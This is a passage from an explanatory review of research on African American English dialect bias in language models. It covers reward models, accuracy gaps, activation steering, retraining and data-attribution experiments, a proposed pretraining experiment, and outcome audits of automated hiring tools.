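Eight of the ten showed a significant difference. Five gave higher scores when the question was in SAE, and three when it was in AAE. The direction also varied by task. Average scores were higher for SAE on programming problems and for AAE on logic and planning problems, with no significant difference for arithmetic. All the effects were small.

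It is unclear whether such a gap would affect a chatbot at all. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that training with a reward model approximates:

chance of an answer after training = chance before training × exp(β × reward) / *Z*

Here β controls how much the rewards count, and *Z* is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers to that question, which makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and two answers are equally likely before training, with rewards of 2 and 1. After training, their chances are 73% and 27%. Now suppose asking the question in AAE lowers both rewards by 0.4, to 1.6 and 0.6. Both numerators and *Z* shrink by the same factor, so the chances are still 73% and 27%.

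A reward model affects a chatbot by ranking different answers to the same question. Yang scored only one answer per question, so the test cannot show whether AAE changes the ranking.

Yang's test of single tokens is also hard to connect to a chatbot's behaviour. The test used the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores of tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with those of tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored higher. But none of these examples is a sensible answer, and the SAE list includes vocabulary from arithmetic problems, so the scores may have little to do with dialect.

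### Reward models and the dialect of the answer

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answers as well as the questions. They started with RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming examples, converted the remaining 1,843 items into AAE with ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules, and tested 17 reward models on both versions.

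A reward model is correct on an item if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE version, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and the better answer was a refusal. One reward model scored the refusal higher in SAE but scored the answer "1234" higher in AAE.

The researchers then ran tests of preference, which gave different results depending on where the AAE came from.

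| Study | What changed | Preferred SAE | Preferred AAE | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rejected Dialects* | Answers, converted to AAE by rule | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| *Rejected Dialects* | Answers to an AAE question, converted by rule | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| *Rejected Dialects* | Texts by people, mostly tweets, with no question | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Yang | Questions rewritten by AAE speakers | 5 | 3 | 2 |

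Both studies found preferences in both directions on text that people had written. Only the text converted by rule produced a uniform preference for SAE, and some of that text is very odd. The rules turned "remember" into "rememba", a plausible spelling, but also "lift each other up" into "lift eat otha up" and "information" into "infermation". AAE-speaking students who had checked the spelling rules rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have given lower scores for misspellings as well as for AAE, and the study did not include misspelled SAE to separate the two effects.

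The human-written texts have a different weakness. Reward models normally score an answer to a question, but Mire and colleagues had to leave the question blank for the tweets. The best test would use questions and answers written by AAE speakers, which the researchers recommend for future work.

The second row of the table matters most for chatbots because it compares different answers to the same question. Every reward model scored an SAE answer to an AAE question above the AAE answer. Training a chatbot on those scores would push it towards replying in SAE. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. The scores apply to the language of the reply and do not measure how the reward models rate the person asking.

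### Where a reward model's bias could come from

The preference data may itself contain too little AAE. Mire and colleagues applied the dialect classifier to the public datasets behind 13 of the reward models and found average AAE scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for their human-written AAE texts. The classifier is unreliable outside tweets, but the gap is large. Mire and colleagues suggest that this shortage could partly explain the reward models' lower accuracy on AAE.

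A reward model also starts from a language model and may keep some of what that model learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, including two that one developer had trained on the same preferences. For a prompt asking what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love". The researchers found a similar difference in the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

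Those results concern values, not dialect, but they show that a reward model's bias need not come from the people who judged the answers. Yang's results suggest that the training between these stages matters too. One reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured SAE by 0.41 points, while another from the same developer, built on the instruction-trained version, favoured AAE by 0.19.

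Yang concludes that the reward models are too inconsistent to correct a dialect gap from pretraining. That fits the finding that human feedback left GPT-3.5's covert stereotypes largely unchanged.

### Accuracy on the same problems

For the last stage, Yang had models answer the ReDial problems. In eight models, including GPT-5.5, accuracy on the AAE versions was 1.5 to 5.7 points lower overall, whether or not the models reasoned step by step. The results for three of the models with step-by-step reasoning show that the gap varied by task:

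| Task | GPT-5.5, SAE and AAE | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE and AAE | Qwen3 8B, SAE and AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 93.6%, 90.4% | 62.0%, 55.9% | 91.7%, 89.1% |
| Logic | 80.4%, 76.8% | 63.5%, 63.8% | 67.4%, 61.9% |
| Arithmetic | 94.0%, 92.0% | 88.3%, 77.0% | 96.3%, 92.7% |
| Planning | 96.4%, 92.9% | 9.8%, 4.0% | 68.9%, 74.7% |

Yang then compared how AAE, damaged characters and translation into other languages affected accuracy in nine open models. The AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the other changes lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Hofmann had reported a similar result in his talk.

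Dropping 15% of the characters disturbed the gradients about as much as AAE did, but the models lost far fewer correct answers. This contrast is the best evidence in the study that AAE causes a problem beyond unfamiliar text. It also weakens the idea that the gradient differences explain the lost accuracy.

However, damaging characters is an imperfect control because it leaves the sentence structure and most of the words in place, whereas a person who rewrites a problem may leave out a detail or make a condition ambiguous. Yang checked that meaning was preserved in the tweets and the rule-made sentences but did not check this for ReDial. Yang also corrected some SAE problems and had a model fix the grammar of one set of arithmetic questions, which may have made the SAE versions slightly easier. Asking people to reword the problems in informal SAE would show how much of the loss comes from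 rewriting alone.

There is little evidence that the four differences add up to the final gap. If extra uncertainty about the question carried through to the answer, changes in the two should be correlated. In the character-by-character test, Yang found a correlation of only 0.001 across 13,197 pairs. The differences may arise separately at each stage, or they may all reflect something the model learned in pretraining.

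### Wrong answers and unfair judgments

Yang's tests measured how well models handle the dialect, but not how they judge its speakers.

A hiring tool could give AAE speakers lower scores because it misreads their answers or because it is prejudiced against them. For example, misreading an applicant's account of a previous job could lower the score even if the model had no prejudice. An employer could test for misreading by asking the tool factual questions about matched AAE and SAE answers, and for prejudice with a matched guise test.

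### Reducing a gap without changing the corpus

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tests whether models continue AAE text in AAE. The researchers used Gemini to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE, then split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and an ending. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six open models they tested preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

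They sorted the AAE tweets by grammatical feature to see which features went with the strongest preference for SAE. In all six models, the preference was strongest for a group of sentence-level constructions, above all negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Habitual "be" belonged to a group with a weaker effect, although it had produced strong stereotypes in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues. The feature that most increases a model's preference for SAE may therefore differ from the one that most increases stereotyping of the speaker. The groups of tweets also differed in other ways, such as topic and length, which could explain some of the variation in preference.

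The researchers reduced the preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for 7,000 pairs of tweets and subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones. They then averaged the differences in each layer to get a direction from SAE towards AAE.

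To choose the layers, they disrupted the AAE features in a text and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE endings. When the model ran, they added a multiple of the direction to each of the four:

new activations = old activations + strength × weight of the layer × direction

The model's weights stay the same. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on endings that matched the dialect of the beginning. The table shows how often the models chose the AAE ending for an AAE beginning.

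| Model | Unchanged | After fine-tuning | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points and hardly changed how often the models chose SAE endings for SAE beginnings. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests changed by at most 2.5 points. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs of generated endings, three AAE speakers on the research team judged the steered ending a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10%. They also found the steered endings less exaggerated.

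The percentages in the table depend heavily on where the researchers split the tweets. In a separate check, splitting at the midpoint raised Phi-4's rate from 40.1% to 60.1% without any steering, because mismatched endings then often had missing or repeated words. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all used the same splits. A measure based on the probabilities of the endings, which depends less on the split, showed a smaller improvement, with the preference for SAE falling by 7% to 21%.

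Steering also made the models' sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) more consistent across dialects. The share of tweet pairs whose two versions got the same label rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, to between 63% and 86%. Not all of the remaining disagreement is dialect bias, because Llama and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their label even between two AAE versions of a tweet.

An auditor who tested one of these models before and after steering would see a smaller gap after steering, even though the pretraining corpus had not changed. The improvement is therefore not evidence of a better corpus.

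The researchers did not test whether steering changes how a model judges AAE speakers. Steering moves the activations closer to those that AAE text produces, so it could conceivably strengthen a stereotype the model associates with the dialect. Before using steering in a hiring tool, a developer would need to run a matched guise test on the steered model.

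## Retraining experiments and tracing bias to documents

To test whether a corpus causes a bias, a researcher has to change the corpus, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Comparing existing models can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways. Yang calls the experiments in *The Dialect Tax* "primarily observational" and names controlled training experiments as the next step.

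Retraining can also mislead, because removing text makes the corpus smaller, and a model may show less bias only because it has learned less overall. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared 16 ordinary language models and found a correlation of 0.75 between performance on language tests and bias. An experiment that removes text therefore needs a control that removes the same amount of other text. It also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and often the order of its training text, because two runs on the same corpus can differ by chance.

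### Removing toxic text and balancing gender

Most experiments of this kind have been impractical because they take too much computing time. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that one training run of BERT, a model from 2018, takes over 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). They instead used a BabyLM, a model that learns from only 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours.

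The researchers first checked that the low-compute model responds to debiasing as BERT does. They applied a range of known debiasing methods to both models, and the resulting changes in bias and performance correlated at 0.98 between the two. The true resemblance is probably weaker, because that statistic weights the two changes to maximize the correlation and is based on a small number of methods.

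The researchers measured bias with two standard sets of sentences, counting how often a model preferred a stereotype to its opposite. A score of 50% means no preference. Toxicity classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful, and the researchers trained models on three altered versions of the corpus.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
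| Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences | fell slightly | rose slightly |
| Toxic sentences removed | fell clearly | fell slightly |
| Same number of harmless sentences removed | no comparable fall | fell slightly |

The third row makes the second convincing because it rules out the smaller corpus as the explanation. The researchers suspect that rewriting helped so little because Llama added its own style and biases to the text.

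In another experiment, the researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender swapped. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%, so for the control they duplicated an equal number of random sentences. Performance fell by the same amount in both cases, but the swapped sentences reduced bias much more. Four random seeds gave similar results. The researchers do not describe repeating the experiment that removed toxic text.

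These experiments are good evidence that pretraining text can cause stereotypes. However, the test sentences name or describe the groups, so they measure something closer to overt than to covert bias. Repeating the experiment for dialect would also take more care, because toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless African American English (AAE). Removing everything they flag would remove ordinary AAE along with the abuse, and it would be unclear which removal caused any change in bias.

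### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained with two random seeds at each step. They then tried several ways of correcting the trained models and used an automated service to rate the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

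| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Preference training without a reward model | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With any of these corrections, it was less toxic. Li and colleagues found signs that its internal calculations represented toxicity more distinctly, which would let a correction reduce toxicity with less effect on its other behavior. Strong steering damaged the model's general language ability, but weak steering did little harm and still left it less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

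The experiment had no control with an equal amount of harmless forum text. Filters had removed much of the coarse and informal writing from C4, so some of the benefit could have come from informal language in general. The ratings also cover what a model writes, not how it judges people.

If the result carried over to dialect, removing every parody of AAE could reduce a model's prejudice but make what remains harder to correct. Barnhart and colleagues found that preference training hardly changed Llama 3's covert associations. A different pretraining corpus might have made them easier to change, but nobody has tested this.

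### Political slant, from corpus to classifier

An earlier experiment traced the effects of changing the training text through to a hate-speech classifier. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected six sets of text of similar size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and Reddit forums. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each set, then measured the models' political leanings by their responses to 62 statements. On a scale from −10 to 10, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, towards the liberal end. Most other shifts were small.

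The researchers then fine-tuned four of the RoBERTa versions on the same hate-speech labels. Overall accuracy barely differed, but the versions varied in how well they recognised hate speech against particular groups.

| Text used for further pretraining | Hate against Black people | Hate against white people | Hate against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
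| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate against white people. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning models also tended to be better at detecting hate against men, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst at this. All these differences are small, and the researchers don't report how much the results for individual groups varied between runs.

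This is a direct test of bias transfer because the labels were identical, so any real difference must come from the earlier text. The researchers had also removed potentially hateful posts before training, so text can skew a classifier without being abusive. This might happen with song lyrics or news reports that quote AAE speakers mainly in stories about crime. But all the versions started from a RoBERTa model already trained on a large corpus, so the experiment shows the effect of adding text, not of the original corpus.

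### How much depends on chance

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten models that differed only in their random seed. Overall scores on one set of stereotype sentences varied by 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. A researcher who trained one model on each of two corpora could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the training text.

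The same study compared models trained on 25 corpora. Five of these combined Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from 0% to 100% in equal steps, the bias scores were 60.97%, 61.82%, 61.40%, 63.49% and 61.92%. Yahia and colleagues conclude that bias does not steadily rise or fall as the mixture changes. However, they used one model per mixture, and scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points in their seed experiment, so most of the variation could be chance. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender bias closer to 50% on both sets of sentences but moved race bias in opposite directions on the two sets.

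Their results on timing are clearer. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even through later training. Early in pretraining, the model also began to favour stereotypes whose words often occur together in its corpus. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that models pick up stereotypes from word patterns as they learn the language. The early timing also suggests that fairly short training runs may be enough to study how bias arises.

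### Influence functions

A retraining experiment tests one change at a time, so it helps to know which documents to change. Training data attribution can help identify them by estimating how much each document affects a particular output. For dialect bias, that output could be the probability the model assigns to "lazy" after a tweet in African American English.

The best-known tool for this is the influence function. It estimates how much a model's loss on a test text would change if someone removed a single training document and retrained the model. Measuring this directly for every page in C4 would take 365 million training runs. The influence function uses only the finished model:

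influence of document *d* on test text *t* = gradient(*t*) × H⁻¹ × gradient(*d*)

A positive score means the document helped the model predict the test text. H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, the test text has the gradient (3, 1), and two documents have the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 4). Without H, the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 for document one and 1 × 4 = 4 for document two. If the loss curves three times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, H⁻¹ divides the first weight's contribution by three. The scores become 2 and 4, so document two now ranks higher.

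For a model with 100 million weights, the Hessian has 10 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method leaves it out and compares gradients, much as Yang did. A more accurate method, K-FAC, approximates it layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss cannot fall any further, which is rarely true of language models. And because it estimates the effect of one document at a time, it can miss the combined effect of many. If a model learns the same stereotype from a thousand jokes, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

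### Do influence functions find the right text?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on questions with a known answer. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model and looked for test items that it now got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten sentences that each version ranked as most influential for those items came from the removed group. The table shows the best of the three versions' results for each kind of text, for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

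| What the removed sentences contained | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Certain questions, or words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Facts linking two names, such as a country and its capital | up to 35% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% |

A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time, but many of the other high-ranking sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". The researchers used a single seed, so they could not check how stable the rankings were.

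In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect text matters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The result held for every pattern in all five models. Influence functions can therefore identify a group of sentences that matters, even if the ranking of individual sentences is unreliable.

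The result also makes the source of a dialect gap harder to find. For 14 of the 15 patterns, fewer than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern itself. If stereotypes work the same way, much of the text that leads a model to associate AAE with laziness may contain neither AAE nor the word "lazy", and an auditor who searched the corpus for insulting imitations would miss it.

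Even when the scores identify the right documents, deleting them may not help much. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2025 experiment by Coalson and others on toxic output from a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Penalising small clusters of words during pretraining reduced toxicity far more, to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. Much of a harmful document may be harmless, and deleting the whole document could remove AAE text that is too scarce to lose.

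*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on different information, such as gradients or shared vocabulary, often ranked the training examples very differently, so two auditors using different methods could blame different documents for the same output.

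For dialect, the scores may also pick out documents just because they look like AAE, since gradients respond strongly to spelling and other surface features. One remedy is to score each document twice for the same tweet, once for "lazy" and once for "hardworking", and subtract one score from the other. This should largely cancel out the effect of the document's resemblance to the tweet. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar subtraction essential for two of their four grammatical patterns. The resulting list would still contain only suspected sources of the bias, and confirming them would require retraining.

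### The missing dialect experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount or source of dialect text in a pretraining corpus and then measured how the model judges speakers, though several come close. Barnhart and colleagues translated half or all of Llama 3's preference data into AAE, but they did so after the model's pretraining and adjusted only a small set of added weights. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) changed the text used for continued pretraining, but it tested how well classifiers handled dialects of German, Italian and Arabic, among others.

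| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Barnhart and colleagues | Share of synthetic AAE in the preference data | Judgments of AAE and SAE writers |
| *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* | Scores used for fine-tuning | Judgments of AAE and SAE writers |
| Painter and colleagues | Text in 18 varieties of English, added in continued pretraining | Accuracy on language tasks |
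| *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* | Altered text, added in continued pretraining | Accuracy on dialect text |
| Yahia and colleagues | Whole pretraining corpus | Stereotypes in standard test sentences |

Researchers could fill part of the gap with existing models. *DataDecide* (2025) is a collection of models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters, and Yahia and colleagues took their mixtures of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline from it. Deas and colleagues estimated that AAE is about 12 times as common in Dolma as in DCLM-Baseline, so a matched guise test on those models would be an easy first check. The result would not be conclusive, because the two sources differ in many ways besides the amount of AAE.

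### A design that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary only the dialect text. Each corpus could have 100 million words, as a BabyLM corpus does, including one million words of tweets. Only the tweets and the replies to them would differ between corpora.

| Corpus | Words of AAE by speakers | Words of AAE by imitators | Words of SAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
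| B | 100,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| E | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| F | 900,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Each corpus would come in two versions, one with neutral replies and one with hostile replies of the same length, all in SAE, for a total of 12 corpora. The researchers would train several models on each, using the same tokenizer and settings, and then give every model the matched guise test of Hofmann and colleagues.

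If scarcity causes the bias, models trained on corpus C should be less biased than models trained on B. If caricature causes it, D should produce more bias than B, and E more than C. Corpora D and F contain the same amount of imitation, so less bias with F would mean that genuine AAE dilutes its effect. If the surrounding text matters, adding hostile replies should increase bias in models trained on corpora with AAE, but not in models trained on corpus A, where all the replies would be to SAE tweets.

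Enough genuine AAE is available. Blodgett and colleagues released 830,000 tweets aligned with African American demographics, or about 7.5 million words at roughly nine words per tweet. AAE speakers would need to check the tweets, because the selection relied partly on where people lived. Imitations of AAE are harder to find. The rates that Deas and colleagues report imply only about 3,800 such documents among the C4 pages their ratings cover, and AAE speakers would have to read the pages to identify them. The genuine and imitated text should also match in topic and amount of swearing, or the comparison would measure the effects of those differences instead.

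The parallel tweets from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* could serve as test material if none of them appear in the training text. The test should include SAE tweets with random errors and in informal style, so that the effect of untidy writing on a model's output is not mistaken for dialect bias.

The number of seeds depends on how much the bias score varies by chance. If *s* is its standard deviation between seeds and each corpus has *n* models, the uncertainty in the difference between two corpora is

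standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*)

In the seed experiment by Yahia and colleagues, *s* was 1.21 points on one set of stereotype sentences. With one model per corpus, the standard error of the difference between corpora would be 1.7 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 3.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. With five models per corpus, the threshold would fall to about 1.5 points. Nobody has published *s* for a matched guise test, but researchers could measure it by running the test on the ten models that Yahia and colleagues used.

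Training five seeds for each of the 12 corpora would take 60 runs, or about 1,800 GPU-hours at the BabyLM rate. Models like those of Li and colleagues, which took up to 192 GPU-hours each, would raise the total to up to about 11,500. The larger models may be necessary because the smallest T5 that Hofmann and colleagues tested had almost no covert bias, while the largest had a good deal. Finding no difference between the corpora with a small model therefore would not rule out the text as a source of bias. It would be sensible to start with small models and repeat the most informative comparisons with larger ones.

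If the corpora produced different amounts of bias, the researchers could fine-tune all the models on the same set of labelled job applications and run the test again. Any remaining difference would be the first direct evidence that dialect text in a pretraining corpus affects how a screening tool treats applicants.

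## Audits of hiring tools

An outcome audit of a hiring tool compares selection rates between groups, so the auditor needs only the tool's decisions and the applicants' group membership. US discrimination law uses much the same comparison. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large independent outcome audit of hiring tools in real use, reported in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They found racial disparities in many jobs, although the tools processed no language.

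### The four-fifths rule

US regulators start from the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, looks for ratios below 0.8, or four fifths. The difference must also be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues tested that with

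z = difference between the two selection rates / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

where *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants. If a tool treated both groups alike, chance would push z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. When a job meets both conditions, the tool has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

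The result can depend on which applications the auditor counts together. Suppose one tool screens people for two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants | 2.9 |
| Second job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for White applicants | 2.8 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

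The pooled figures show perfect equality, even though the tool has an adverse impact on a different group in each job, including Black applicants for the first.

An audit can also miss a problem when there are few applicants. With 20 applicants of each race instead of 100, the first job's ratio would still be 0.60, but z would fall to 1.3 and the job would pass.

Adverse impact can prompt an investigation and count as evidence in court, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

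### One vendor and 156 employers

The vendor, pymetrics, assessed job applicants with online games. Its data covered December 2018 to December 2022, when 3.4 million people sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each application, a model either recommended the applicant or did not. The employer made the final decision, but positions averaged 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think recruiters rarely looked at applicants the model had not recommended.

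Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the threshold. The vendor's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32%.

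Grouping the positions by occupation was enough to hide most of the problem again. These are the results for Black applicants:

| Occupation | Positions | Impact ratio for the occupation | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |
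| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |

Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8 as an occupation, and it had just eight positions.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.87% of their total, to positions with adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of these applications would have gone forward. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 14.74% and 29,320. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.70%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, incorrectly gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants rather than of their applications.

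The 10.62% is about 82 of 772 positions. The researchers excluded the rest of the 1,746 positions because too few applicants had stated their race. Running hundreds of significance tests produces some positive results by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, the figure would be 17.6%. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to a regulator, who can choose which employers to investigate.

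Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected. But the rule also pushes the count up, because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several groups often owes part of its lead to luck. The significance test doesn't correct for this.

Stanford HAI also states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study didn't test this, because nobody knows whom the same employers would have rejected without the models. In an earlier experiment, other economists sent invented résumés to large US firms and estimated that the firms discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs. This measure differs from adverse impact, so comparing the two percentages cannot show whether the vendor's models did better or worse than ordinary hiring.

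### A racial gap without dialect

Applicants for jobs screened by pymetrics played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who played like the employees.

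This process doesn't score what applicants write or say, so African American English (AAE) had no obvious way to affect the result. Applicants presumably had to read instructions, which might have slowed some of them down. Many of them also weren't American, and the most common city in the data was London.

The gap may have started with the choice of employees. If a firm's staff in a role were mostly White and Asian, and Black applicants tended to play some games differently, the classifier would learn to score the staff's way of playing higher. This is a guess, because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the vendor developed its models. The vendor says it adjusts each model to avoid adverse impact, and outside researchers it paid found that seven models met that constraint during training. A model that passes such a check can still have an adverse impact in use, because applicants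 may differ from the people in the test data.

The pymetrics results show that gaps in selection rates of this size can arise with no dialect involved. If an auditor found the same rates in a tool that scores written answers, dialect would be an obvious possible cause, but she would have good reason to be cautious about recommending that AAE be added to the training data.

### When several employers use the same models

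The data included each person's applications to different employers, so Bommasani and colleagues could also count how many people the models rejected for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. The vendor's average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position had that rate and the rejections were independent, fewer than 2 in 10,000 of these applicants would have received no recommendations.

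Some of this happened because employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant to two of those employers could get the same score twice, and because the vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days. But when the researchers had 495 models assess 939 applicants, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Applicants would have needed to apply to at least 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

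For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with invented résumés, which covered 83,000 applications to 108 firms. Rejections in that experiment were about as scattered as chance would predict. The researchers suggest that the clustering in their own data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the experiment's designers made the résumés about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant may do badly everywhere, even if every employer uses a different method. The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' ability.

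If several employers screen written answers with the same language model, an applicant who writes "she be working late" could face the same dialect bias at each of them. Switching to another model might not help much, since all 19 models Törnberg tested rated writers of African American English as less hireable on average.

### The same words in different accents

Schlosser (*Accent bias*, November 2026) reported on a University of Washington matched guise test of speech. In both interviews and tests, Google's and OpenAI's models scored Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower than American and British ones, although all the speakers read the same script.

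The speakers all used the same script, so the gap must come from how the recordings sound. Accent is the most likely reason, but pace, pitch and microphone quality can also vary between speakers, a problem that Lambert's team met in 1960. The test also covers only pronunciation, so it would miss any further penalty for grammar that AAE speakers might face when answering in their own words.

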